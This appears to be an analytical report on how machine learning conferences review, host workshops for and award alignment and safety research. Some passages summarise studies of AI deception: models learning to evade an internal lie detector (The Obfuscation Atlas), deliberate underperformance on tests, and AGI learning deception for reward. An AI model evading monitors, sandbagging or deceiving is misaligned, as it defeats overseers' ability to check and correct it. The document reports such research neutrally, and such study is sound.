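An agent foundations paper might prove a theorem about when an agent would allow people to switch it off. Reviewers can check the proof, and writing one doesn't require a large budget. The assumptions and significance are harder to judge. NeurIPS tells reviewers to weigh a theorem's assumptions against its novelty and the norms of the existing literature, but much of the agent foundations literature consists of preprints and forum posts that most reviewers have never read. Reviewers may also look for progress on a problem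 that the community already studies. Alignment theorists have worked on the off switch for years, but a reviewer who proves bounds on learning algorithms may not consider them part of that community.

Diaz-Rodriguez makes the fairer criticism that theorems about idealised systems seldom predict anything measurable about real ones. A theorist can answer this by naming an observation that would count against the theorem's relevance. Much of agent foundations contains only definitions and arguments, so a reviewer has no proof or experiment to check.

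For the third paper, researchers ask 300 people to check an AI system's answers, and half of the people use a tool meant to expose mistakes. NeurIPS lists unique data as a sign of significance, and the result bears directly on whether people can supervise AI. But the paper has no new algorithm, and a newer model may replace the one it tests before the study ends.

Interviews by Bo and colleagues suggest how technical safety researchers might judge qualitative research. Some interviewees knew little about qualitative methods, and one thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Many preferred "uplift" studies, randomised trials that produce a single estimate of how much an AI system improves people's performance. One interviewee called existing trials of people working with AI badly designed and poorly controlled, so a reviewer who rejects such a trial may be objecting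 to its quality rather than to the method.

In the survey, respondents rated how useful different methods would be for four AI risks. Researchers who study AI's social effects preferred human studies to automated ones by 0.74 points. The preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers, and another 0.33 points weaker for future risks. Together, these estimates imply that technical researchers are almost indifferent between the two approaches for severe, distant risks such as human extinction, which alignment researchers often study.

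Respondents saw shortages of time and money as much bigger barriers than reviewers, however. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the effect on publication at only 1.0 and the effect on their careers at 0.93. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another had to drop a study with an estimated cost of $300,000 after losing a grant. That study involved neuroscience and was probably unusually expensive, but even a much cheaper one would cost many times as much as running a benchmark.

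These averages may hide some influence from reviewers. One doctoral student said their adviser only wanted better benchmark results. The student planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research and "shoehorn in" other interests. Another interviewee avoided human studies for fear that theorists would dismiss them as "'woman' research". Advisers know what conferences accept, so students who follow their advice don't submit papers that reviewers might have rejected.

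### Papers that got in without winning a comparison

Machine learning venues do sometimes accept conceptual alignment papers. ICLR published *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), a self-described position paper. It argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical systems that surpass people at many critical tasks, could learn to act deceptively to earn higher rewards. Its main contribution is this argument, rather than a new algorithm or a record score. It may have helped that Ngo and colleagues reason from how companies train today's models, because machine learning reviewers can test such an argument against what they already know. They would find this harder with a paper that starts from an abstract definition of an agent.

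An example from outside alignment is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods. Lotfi and colleagues quote a reviewer who thought the work "may not yet be quite strong enough" for NeurIPS. The conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

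These examples are only illustrations, and they come from papers that succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues chose theirs because it became famous, and nobody can choose a paper that was rejected and forgotten. ICLR's public reviews allow a better test because they include rejected papers. Researchers could take every alignment submission from several years, record the reasons reviewers gave, and compare how often reviewers asked for more experiments or more baselines (existing methods to compare against) in each kind of work. They would still need independent judges of merit, because reviewers are sometimes right to ask for more evidence.

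### The case for demanding claims that can be checked

Alignment research especially needs strict standards because many of its claims concern systems that don't exist yet, and a persuasive writer can defend such a claim for years without any evidence refuting it. The history of AI before benchmarks shows the risk. Researchers made large promises, funders judged them by their confidence, and the whole field suffered when the promises failed. Measurable results also protect newcomers. The statistical speech recognition team could prove its approach by recognising more words correctly, whether or not linguists approved of it.

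The demand for measurable results also has a practical justification, because a busy reviewer can check a table of results fairly quickly, while a long conceptual argument takes more time and depends more on the reviewer's taste. If conferences dropped the demand and put nothing in its place, reviewers would probably judge papers by whether the author's way of thinking was familiar to them. This would help alignment theorists little, because there are few of them.

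Lotfi and colleagues reply that alignment differs in kind from the problems that researchers designed benchmarks for. Whether a system is aligned or safe depends on standards that people have to work out and still dispute, unlike the question of whether a photograph contains a bird, which has the same correct answer whoever asks. A benchmark chosen too early would then speed up progress toward whichever definition happened to catch on first.

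This argument is persuasive about values, but it doesn't apply to all alignment research. If researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and test whether an interpretability tool can find it, the question has a definite answer, just as it does when a classifier is tested on whether a photograph shows a bird. Whether a proof is valid also has a definite answer.

A more damaging objection is that a score can be easy to check and still measure the wrong thing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critiques of benchmarking and reports evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate closely with a model's general capabilities. A reviewer who asks for a better safety score may therefore be rewarding a more capable model. The paper also cites work showing that developers can deliberately make a model underperform on a test, which weakens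 the result as evidence of safety.

So the arguments for the field's standards justify asking every paper for a claim that could turn out to be wrong and for evidence that bears on it, but they don't justify everything reviewers now ask for. Diaz-Rodriguez similarly recommends that reviewers check whether data, simulations or counterexamples could contradict an idea, and that they not reject it mainly for lacking a record score. A theorem about off switches and a trial with 300 people can both pass this test. A purely verbal argument about future AI may also pass if its author says what would refute it, but many such arguments would fail.

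### Judging a paper by its own kind

NeurIPS has now written some of this into its rules. In *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS (2026) asks main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types. Reviewers fill in the same form for every paper but interpret the criteria according to its type. None of NeurIPS's 16 example papers for its types and tracks is about alignment, so the last column of this table suggests where alignment papers might go.

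| Type | Main contribution | Instruction to reviewers | Possible alignment paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most papers | Apply the ordinary criteria | An experiment on a model's internal workings |
| Theory | Analysis and proofs | Do not penalise a lack of experiments | A theorem on when an agent accepts being switched off |
| Use-Inspired | An approach to a specific real-world need | Check that the need is real, and welcome unusual datasets | A tool that helps doctors catch an AI system's errors |
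| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea, too broad to validate in one paper | Set a high bar for significance and originality | A new account of how AI systems acquire goals |
| Negative Results | An understanding of why something fails or cannot be done | Set a high bar, and require surprise but no remedy | Evidence that a trusted safety technique fails |

Papers that prove theorems benefit most from the guidelines. Their authors can cite the written rule that a theory paper needs no experiments, and an area chair can use the same rule to discount a review that asks for them. The guidelines also recognise a new mathematical framework or definition as a significant contribution, and much agent foundations work offers one. But the guidelines don't ensure that reviewers will care about a paper's question.

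The NeurIPS paper type "Concept & Feasibility" helps conceptual work less than its name suggests. NeurIPS still wants strong support for the claims, and directs partly supported ideas to workshops. Both of its examples of the type, a new kind of neural network and a faster statistical algorithm, reported experiments on data. A purely verbal argument probably belongs in the separate position paper track, which has its own review form.

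Whether a study of people qualifies as a Use-Inspired paper depends largely on its topic, because such a paper must start from a need that users outside NeurIPS already have. Doctors who rely on an AI system today have such a need, but a study of how people might supervise systems far more capable than themselves has no users yet, so it would have to compete as a General paper.

Negative results matter a great deal in alignment because it is useful to know that a safeguard doesn't work. NeurIPS doesn't require these papers to propose a fix, which removes a common reason for rejecting them. But the result has to contradict a widely held belief, and a reviewer who never trusted the safeguard can call its failure unsurprising.

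Neither authors nor reviewers can change a paper's type after submission, so a wrong guess can hurt its chances. Cautious authors may also choose General because of the high bars, even when another type fits better. The computer vision conference ECCV uses a similar scheme and tells authors whose papers span several categories to choose "Algorithms / General", where reviewers apply criteria close to the traditional ones. Many alignment papers mix an argument, a small theorem and a modest experiment, so a rule like ECCV's would send them to the reviewers whose instructions have changed least.

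## Who chooses the workshops and special tracks, and what do they do for a new line of work?

Researchers whose papers don't fit any of the main track's categories can submit them to a workshop, a day of talks, posters and discussion on one subject, held alongside the main conference. Workshops also have gatekeepers. A conference panel decides which teams may hold one, and those teams choose the speakers and papers.

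*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops as informal places to discuss work in progress and form communities. NeurIPS keeps workshop papers out of its proceedings, so authors can normally submit a fuller version to a main track later. This makes workshop papers less prestigious, but it also means a mistaken acceptance does the conference little harm, so organisers can take more risks with unusual work.

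### How conferences pick their workshops

This year's NeurIPS workshops run from December 11 to 13 in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 proposals, 454 of them valid, and accepted 102, or 22.5% of the valid ones. That rate is slightly below the main track's in 2025. The workshop chairs invited 1,021 reviewers, mostly from past years' lists of top reviewers, and 353 agreed. At least two of them read each proposal. The six chairs then chose the workshops by consensus, using the reviews but also aiming for a balance among research areas, applications and theory.

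A workshop lets authors avoid the main track's reviewers, but its organisers first have to convince people from much the same pool that the topic matters.

ICML gave the decision to even fewer people. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) explain that they chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals without outside reviewers. One of the two read each proposal and removed it if it had any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or a topic of doubtful relevance to ICML. About 70 remained, and they believed all of these would have made great workshops. They then compared proposals on similar topics and made the last cuts partly on "our personal taste as scientists". Few gatekeepers in machine learning have said so openly that they relied on taste, and two people's taste affects a selection of 44 workshops far more than one of 6,500 papers.

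The chairs seem to have favoured variety. At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, but only eight accepted titles mention agents, an acceptance rate of about 13%, compared with 19% for everything else. An unusual topic can therefore have better odds than a fashionable one if the chairs consider it relevant.

### What organisers have to show

NeurIPS reviewers judge a workshop proposal partly on the quality of its organisers and speakers. Zamzmi and colleagues ask that organisers have experience running events and encourage them to line up speakers in advance. They recall that reviewers in earlier years found it hard to argue for a workshop without at least a few confirmed speakers. An established group can meet these expectations with a few emails, but a new group has to persuade well-known people to travel, since NeurIPS allows at most an hour of remote talks,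 and only in emergencies.

The rules on reviewing and submissions are even harder for a small field to meet. Organisers should plan for three reviews per paper and at most three papers per reviewer, so a workshop that expects 40 papers needs at least 40 reviewers. Organisers can't give talks at their own workshop, and neither they nor their students and postdocs can submit papers to it. With a team of six organisers, the submission rule would exclude few of the likely authors in interpretability but could exclude a noticeable share in agent foundations.

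These requirements are reasonable in themselves, because a badly run workshop wastes a room that another group wanted, and the conflict rules stop organisers from promoting their own work. Other rules help newcomers: a returning series must add organisers who haven't run it before, and being part of a series isn't supposed to affect the decision. Zamzmi and colleagues also criticise long lists of "celebrity" speakers with little connection to the topic.

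In 2026, NeurIPS limited each workshop to eight organisers and barred anyone from being an organiser on more than two proposals. ICML (2026) also introduced the limit of eight. The cap on proposals stops a few prominent people from lending their names to many teams as organisers, though they can still do so as speakers. Neu and Paquette noticed that many of the agentic proposals shared invited speakers.

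At least ten of the 102 workshops accepted at NeurIPS have titles that identify them as a second or later edition. One series, Agents in the Wild, held its second workshop at ICML in July and will hold its third at NeurIPS. But NeurIPS publishes only the proposals it accepts, so outsiders can't tell whether returning teams are accepted more often than new ones.

### Safety workshops since 2015

AAAI held an early workshop series on AI, ethics and society in 2015, 2016 and 2017. Speakers at the *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017) discussed topics such as social attitudes to AI rebellion. Researchers at ICML and NeurIPS began with more familiar language. In *CfP*, the call for papers for the ICML workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, Steinhardt (2016) asked how people can be confident that a system will keep performing well on new or hostile inputs, and gave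 autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants as examples.

The same workshop, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, ran at NeurIPS that December. Its abstract also covered how to deploy autonomous systems safely at a scale where people can't monitor them, which is close to what researchers now call scalable oversight. The organisers came from Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and Toronto, and the event featured 29 papers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge co-sponsored it and described such workshops as a way to "embed safety in the wider field". CSER is concerned with human extinction, but the workshop was introduced with examples from cars and surgery. This framing wasn't dishonest, since the problems overlap, and it probably made the topic easier for a selection panel to accept.

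ICML hosted another edition of *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* in 2017, on robustness, awareness of change and adaptation. At NeurIPS that year, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues put alignment in the title of their workshop, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, which was about how to build systems that reliably pursue what their users intend. Three of the five organisers had also run the 2016 NeurIPS workshop. The safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, left the conference thinking that near-term safety was mainstream and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream".

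By 2022, organisers could openly raise the most speculative risks. The ML Safety Newsletter (2022) advertised a NeurIPS workshop on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, with prizes for papers that discussed their relevance to reducing catastrophic or existential risks. More recent workshops have often focused on a single method, such as the one on mechanistic interpretability held at NeurIPS in 2025 and at ICML this year.

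The table sorts the 2026 workshops by what their titles mention, leaving out those on privacy, general trustworthiness and child safety.

| Subject | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Interpretability as a Science; Interpretability for Discovery; Interpreting Agent Behavior; XAI4Science | Mechanistic Interpretability; Compositional Learning: Safety, Interpretability, and Agents |
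| Safety and security of agents and language models | Agents in the Wild; Foundations of Language Model Security; Who Verifies the Agents? | Agents in the Wild; Failure Modes in Agentic AI |
| Evaluation | Trustworthy AI Evaluation; Can We Trust the Judge?; Evaluation of Interactive Agents | Combining Theory and Benchmarks |
| Alignment and post-training | Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems; PALM (aligned long-term memory); two workshops on post-training | Pluralistic Alignment |
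| Technical governance | None | Technical AI Governance Research |
| Scalable oversight | None | None |
| Control and scheming | None | None |
| Agent foundations | None | None |

Workshop titles are a rough guide to what each workshop covers. A paper on scalable oversight might suit "Can We Trust the Judge?", and one on control might suit "Who Verifies the Agents?". The nearest match for agent foundations is a NeurIPS workshop called "Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory", which may well focus on agents built from today's language models. Still, as in Silva and Oduro's count of main-track papers, interpretability is well represented and agent foundations is nearly absent. The organisers of ICML and NeurIPS may have turned down a workshop on agent foundations, or nobody may have proposed one.

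Public information about who pays for workshops is patchy. NeurIPS provides a room, equipment and five registrations, and some organisers have raised outside money to bring in speakers, according to its call for workshops (NeurIPS, 2026). Zamzmi and colleagues don't include funders in their list of what a proposal must contain. Institutional backing is sometimes easier to find. *Foundations of LLM Post-Training in Changing Environments* (ELLIS, 2026) lists the joint organisers of one of the post-training workshops as the universities of Warwick and Oxford, the institute EIT, and the Paris and Oxford units of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

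### Do workshops lead to the main track?

Workshops and special tracks probably help a new line of work. Authors get comments from people who know the subject, and authors who present at NeurIPS in mid-December would have about six weeks to revise their papers before an ICML deadline like this year's. Organisers also build a list of reviewers who know the topic, and program chairs could recruit from it.

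Workshops alone don't seem to do much quickly. Four years after the 2016 workshops, the ten conferences Silva and Oduro studied together accepted only 34 safety papers. Most of the growth in safety papers came after 2023, which fits the spread of chatbots much better than the timing of the workshops. The early workshops may have had more effect on people's careers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped organise the 2016 and 2017 NeurIPS workshops, has co-chaired AAAI's special track on alignment since it began. His is only one career, but it shows how a workshop organiser can later become a gatekeeper.

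Popular topics attract both workshops and papers, so comparing topics with and without workshops wouldn't show whether workshops affect the main track. Interpretability would probably have several workshops even if they had no such effect.

ICML's selection offers a better comparison. Neu and Paquette had about 70 proposals they considered good enough and room for 44. If they released the roughly 26 near misses, researchers could track main-track submissions and acceptances on the topics of both the accepted workshops and the near misses for several years. A rise in submissions alone would suggest that workshops attract authors, while a rise in the acceptance rate would suggest better papers or more sympathetic reviewers. The comparison would be imperfect because the chairs might have favored topics that were about to grow anyway, and 26 is a small number.

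### AAAI's track on alignment

A special track gives a subject more legitimacy than a workshop can, because its papers appear in the conference's proceedings. AAAI introduced one on alignment for its 2025 conference. According to the *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* (2024), the purpose was to put alignment problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

The track has its own chairs and its own criteria. Reviewers ask whether a paper addresses a problem central to alignment, whether it engages with earlier alignment research, whether it offers a new method or perspective, and whether its evaluation shows that the approach is useful. The criterion about earlier research helps alignment theorists, whose literature a main-track reviewer may never have read, but it could count against an ethicist or philosopher who came to the same problem from another field.

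The track has 66 papers in the 2025 proceedings (AAAI, 2025) and 106 in the 2026 proceedings (AAAI, 2026). Most are on familiar subjects such as jailbreaks, preference training and robustness, but the 2025 volume includes four theoretical or conceptual papers that might be hard to publish elsewhere. One extends the off-switch game, a model of when an agent lets people turn it off, to cases where neither side has full information. Another is about rules for scoring predictions that can affect the outcomes they predict. The third covers what can be inferred about an agent's goals from its behaviour, and the fourth covers what would make an AI system a person.

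Those four papers make up 6% of the 66, while agent foundations made up 1.7% of all the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted. If their data includes AAAI's track and they classed all four as agent foundations, the track published about half of the agent foundations papers they found for 2025. The 2026 volume has a similar number of these papers in a larger total. One is a complexity analysis of how hard it is for people and AI systems to reach agreement.

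Other papers in the track have little to do with alignment. The 2026 volume includes a benchmark for writing Chinese essays, a system for diagnosing melanoma and a measure of how realistic three-dimensional shapes look. Authors choose the track and AAAI doesn't transfer papers between tracks, so a loosely related paper can only be accepted or rejected where it was submitted. Because the track accepts such papers, acceptance is weaker evidence that a paper is good alignment research. Neither volume lists rejected papers, so we can't tell from them whether alignment papers are accepted more often in this track than in the main one.

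The track continues in 2027 with 22 keywords, up from 12, including separate ones for scalable oversight, corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction), and control and monitoring (AAAI, 2026). If AAAI uses the keywords to match papers with reviewers, the longer list should help avoid the problem of a single category for all of safety, although agent foundations still has no keyword. AAAI has also added a criterion for datasets, benchmarks, tools and rigorous measurement. This won't harm theorists if reviewers treat it as one possible contribution, but some may expect it of every paper, as reviewers in the main track tend to do.

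A few people make these decisions. The five chairs in 2025 came from MIT, Anthropic and the Montreal institute Mila. There were three in 2026, and the two for 2027 both work at MIT. Only Hadfield-Menell has served in all three years.

### Position papers at ICML and NeurIPS

Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) write in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* that ICML's 2024 position paper track inspired theirs, which received 657 submissions in its first year.

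The track was much harder to get into than the main one. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of the 496 papers left after withdrawals and early rejections, or about 8%. The chairs wanted to give a few papers a lot of attention, so they turned down some that had received high scores. They also rejected some excellent papers because their topics needed specialised knowledge, which might limit discussion. This policy deliberately puts specialised work at a disadvantage, and that would obviously include a paper on the foundations of agency.

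Many people complained that the 2025 track was biased against technical topics, whereas the usual complaint about machine learning venues is that they favour them. In a post on changes for the next year, NeurIPS (2026) attributes some of the imbalance to papers that belonged in the main track, but concedes that the reviewer pool may also have been skewed toward certain kinds of expertise. Organisers seldom admit that their choice of reviewers may have affected which topics got in.

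Their remedy for 2026 was to share a pool of reviewers with the other tracks. This should help technical arguments, but reviewers used to main-track papers may expect experiments from a position paper too. The written rules would not support them, because in its 2026 call for position papers, NeurIPS (2026) accepts reasoning, experiments or a synthesis of literature as support. It also welcomes topics that interest only a small community. But NeurIPS requires technical grounding for claims about machine learning systems, and warns that the urgency of a position is no excuse for weak argument, which is especially relevant to alignment researchers who write about catastrophe.

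Some conceptual work still has no obvious place. NeurIPS wants position papers to argue for what should be done, so someone proposing a definition of agency would have to recast it as advice to the field. NeurIPS may also reject a position paper that clearly fits another track, and authors can't switch tracks after submitting.

### The dispute over AI-written position papers

In 2026 the NeurIPS position track required people to write their papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They report that they rejected 178 papers without review, 18.4% of submissions, and asked authors for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule (NeurIPS, 2026).

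Pangram divides a paper into passages and estimates how likely each is to contain AI-generated text. It flags a passage if that probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of papers scored 100%. A long passage can contain much human writing, so the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words, which cut the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

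Seventy-seven papers were rejected because they scored 90% or more on the shorter passages. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had another factor counting against them, such as an author with several solo submissions or another rejected paper. The last 22 scored at least 50% although their authors had declared no use of AI or made no declaration. These 178 had no ordinary right of appeal. For the other 123 papers, which scored between 80% and 90%, authors could submit earlier versions to show that the substance came before the AI's edits.

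The detector rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI text. It flagged none of the 159 papers from FAccT 2022, which predate ChatGPT. The chairs cite a false positive rate below 0.1%, and *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026) reports a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from Pangram's own audits. Even at 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about one paper in a batch this size.

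Writing that mixes human and AI text is harder to judge. The chairs took passages from ten old papers, had a language model alter them in several ways, and found that Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses. But even if Pangram wrongly flagged about a quarter of passages for a given permitted use, it would flag none in a sample of ten about 5% of the time. An author who had AI polish or translate a whole paper would run that risk in every passage. The chairs acknowledge that some cases are borderline, but argue that reviewers shouldn't have to work out whether the authors checked the AI's text.

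That argument is fair given how many papers reviewers already handle, and nothing suggests that the chairs singled out a topic. They published no breakdown by subject, so the effect on alignment papers is unknown. Researchers with an experiment to report can submit to the main track, which has a different AI policy, but those whose whole contribution is an argument can often submit only to the position track.

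## Do prizes change what researchers work on?

Research topics tend to grow faster after a scientist who works on them wins a prize, though some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) linked 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines, and compared those topics with similar ones that had no prize.

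### Growth after a prize

Most prizes go to people rather than topics, so Jin and colleagues had to infer which topics each prize honoured. They counted every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which probably included some the prize committee did not have in mind.

For each prize topic they found five others in the same discipline that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. The match had to hold in every one of those years and on six measures, including papers, citations and the number of eminent scientists. They measured the gap after the prize as

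Δ = log(Y) − log(Ỹ)

where Y is the prize topic's figure for a given year and Ỹ is the average for its five matches. If Δ is 0 there is no gap, and otherwise e^Δ − 1 gives the gap as a proportion. For papers, Δ was 0.335 ten years after the prize, so prize topics were producing 39.8% more than their matches.

| Measure | Lead of prize topics after ten years |
|---|---|
| Papers | 39.8% |
| Citations | 32.6% |
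| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25.0% |
| Scientists who kept publishing on the topic | 54.8% |
| Scientists new to the topic | 36.7% |
| The discipline's most cited scientists working on the topic | 47.4% |

Topics varied a lot around these averages. Only 60% of prize topics grew more than their matches, compared with about 50% expected if prizes made no difference.

The citation gap was wider when the prize honoured recent work, belonged to a single discipline or came with money. An increase of one standard deviation in recency was associated with a 14.6% larger gap, compared with 5.3% for discipline-specific prizes and 1.9% for prizes with money.

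Jin and colleagues describe their test as non-causal, with good reason. Prize committees are made up of experts, who hear about promising results before these show up in publication counts, so they can know that one of two topics with identical histories is about to take off. The timing also suggests some foresight, since the gap opened in the first year after the prize. Research often takes longer than that to plan, carry out and publish, so scientists had probably started many of the earliest extra papers before the announcement.

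Extra funding doesn't seem to be the explanation, at least in biomedicine. Among 2,853 prize topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, funding stayed flat after the prize. The results also count against an older idea that scientists take a prize as a sign that the best work on a topic is over. But they can't show whether prize committees attract people to a topic or are good at predicting where people will go.

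### What an award does for a scientist's earlier papers

The French Academy has only 40 seats, so some people who never got in were as good as those who did. The sociologist Robert Merton suggested comparing a winner with the person in the imaginary "41st chair", which would be a cleaner way to isolate the effect of the honour itself.

*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) came close to this by studying scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research foundation, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The title refers to Merton's "Matthew effect", the extra credit that already famous scientists get for work of the same quality. An HHMI appointment is a major honour, but it also brings a large research budget, which could improve the winner's later work. The study therefore looked at articles the winners had published before their appointment.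 It paired 3,636 of these with articles by scientists who had won early-career prizes but not the appointment. Paired articles came out in the same journal and year and had collected citations at nearly the same rate.

The award made little difference overall. Only articles from the year before the appointment clearly benefited, gaining about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, compared with an average of 68 for the control articles. Most older articles gained little or nothing.

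Matching only the scientists' records would have exaggerated the effect. When Azoulay and colleagues did this for articles written after the appointment, the winners had a sizeable lead, but more than a third of it disappeared when they also required the paired articles to come from the same journal.

Awards increased citations most for unfamiliar work. The increase was about twice as large for articles in less prestigious journals, and it went mainly to articles that covered newer subjects or drew on several fields. Younger and less eminent winners also benefited more. Readers seem to rely on an award when they can't easily judge the work. If the same is true in machine learning, an award would do more for a paper on agent foundations than for another interpretability experiment. It might not attract many researchers from other fields, though, because the extra citations came slightly more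 from a paper's own field than from elsewhere.

Awards also tend to go to people who already have some. Jin and colleagues cite Ma and Uzzi (2018), who found that the number of prizes had grown but that a small network of elite scientists and their former students was winning more and more of them. Winning one prize also raised a scientist's chance of winning another. Harriet Zuckerman made a similar observation in 1992, according to *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation*. A line of research that misses out on early prizes could therefore be less likely to win later ones.

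### How the conferences choose their winners

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR give most of their awards to individual new papers, soon after accepting them. These awards recognise recent work and are specific to one discipline, the two features associated with the most growth in Jin and colleagues' data. But the prizes in that study mostly went to people with a body of work, so the growth figures may not apply to awards for single papers.

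According to *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the four program chairs picked 53 candidates using reviewers' scores and area chairs' nominations, with some from each of eight subject areas. The chairs cut these to 22, looking for lasting value, a variety of topics and "interest beyond a niche subcommunity". An excellent paper on agent foundations could easily fail the last criterion. A committee of 11 then read anonymised copies, with two members assigned to each paper, and gave awards to seven. The two chairs of the position paper track chose that track's winners themselves from area chairs' nominations.

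ICLR's 2026 committee used a harsher filter, described in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026). Area chairs had flagged 20 papers and 17 had very high scores, with one paper on both lists, which made 36 candidates. Each of the 12 committee members took three, asked experts about them and could normally put forward one at most. Seven put forward none. One member, with outside advice, could therefore eliminate a paper, and 31 were eliminated this way. The committee could see the authors' names. It calls the process "inherently subjective" and admits that experts can disagree about some of the best research.

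A paper that divides its reviewers rarely gets a very high average score, so it can realistically get onto either list only if an area chair nominates it.

At NeurIPS in 2025, the program chairs and datasets track chairs nominated the award committee, and other organisers approved it. NeurIPS (2025) published a long justification for each winner but did not explain how it chose a shortlist. Earlier announcements vary in what they disclose. *Announcing the ICLR 2023 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients* (Wang, 2023) quotes several committee members, and *Outstanding Paper Awards* (Chen, Han and colleagues) gives each ICML 2023 winner a paragraph. *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards* (Choi, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) spends about a sentence on each honourable mention. ICLR (2025) and *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) give no reasons for individual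 papers.

| Awards | First pool of candidates | Committee members | Papers honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 67 | 29 | 9 |
| ICML 2023 | 32 | 5 | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Not published | 6, plus 8 for datasets | 6 |
| ICLR 2024 | 44 | 8 | 16 |
| ICLR 2025 | 36 | 9 | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Not published | 14 | 7 |
| ICLR 2026 | 36 | 12 | 3 |
| ICML 2026 | 53 | 11 | 7, plus 2 position papers |

Eighty-eight people filled the 102 places on the committees in the table. Twelve served more than once, and two of those, Yoav Artzi and Luke Zettlemoyer, served three times. That is a fair amount of turnover for work that needs senior researchers, so no small group controls these awards, though the members may still share a preference.

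The conferences also give "test of time" awards to papers about ten years old. For its 2026 award, ICML shortlisted eight papers based on citations and scholarly reputation, then consulted leading researchers. An award chosen this way mostly follows the field's interests, because a topic has to be popular before its papers can qualify.

### Which safety papers have won

Seven of the 62 honoured papers deal fairly directly with AI safety or alignment. The list doesn't cover ICML 2024 and 2025 or NeurIPS 2024 and 2026.

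| Paper | Award | Subject | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Watermark for Large Language Models | ICML 2023, outstanding paper | Detecting AI-written text | New technique, theory and experiments |
| Direct Preference Optimization | NeurIPS 2023, runner-up | Alignment training | New algorithm and experiments |
| DecodingTrust | NeurIPS 2023, outstanding benchmark | Trustworthiness of GPT models | Benchmark |
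| Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models | ICLR 2024, honourable mention | Agent foundations | Theory |
| Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep | ICLR 2025, outstanding paper | Alignment training | Experiments |
| The Obfuscation Atlas | ICML 2026, honourable mention | Training models against lie detectors | Experiments and proofs |
| The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit | ICML 2026, outstanding position paper | Misuse of alignment methods | Argument from real cases |

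A stricter reader might drop the watermark paper, and a more generous one might add *Artificial Hivemind*, a NeurIPS 2025 winner. *Artificial Hivemind* found that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and it presents this as a long-term safety risk.

No author appears on more than one of the seven papers, so these awards at least haven't all gone to one small group of authors. The only overlap between judges and winners is Chelsea Finn, who co-authored *Direct Preference Optimization* and was on the NeurIPS 2023 awards committee for the main track. Globerson and colleagues write that NeurIPS took conflicts of interest into account, but they don't explain how.

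In its published reasons, the ICML committee praised *The Obfuscation Atlas* for combining experiments with proofs. *The Obfuscation Atlas* trained language models on coding tasks and penalised them whenever a detector that reads a model's internal activity flagged a lie. Some models learned to evade the detector, but combining a strong penalty with a limit on how far training could change the model prevented this. The committee called the problem important, but thought that talk of a model's "deception" and "honesty" could seem "somewhat anthropomorphic". Much alignment research uses such terms, and reviewers who share this unease might mark it down as a result.

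The position paper award went to a critique of the field. According to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026), the paper argues that governments and companies can use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation as easily as for preventing harm. One of its examples is Chinese companies that filter political content out of their models' answers. The award shows that a conceptual paper about alignment can win if it is tied to current events. It isn't much evidence of sympathy for the kind of theory that Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel would like conferences to publish.

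Interpretability looks underrepresented among the winners compared with what the main conferences publish. It makes up about a third of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted, but among the winners only *The Obfuscation Atlas* relies on reading a model's internal workings. Much of this gap comes from definitions. Under Silva and Oduro's rule on research into how networks represent information, at least two more winners could count: an ICLR 2024 paper on how a small network learns from examples in its input and a NeurIPS 2025 paper on how models store more features than they have dimensions.

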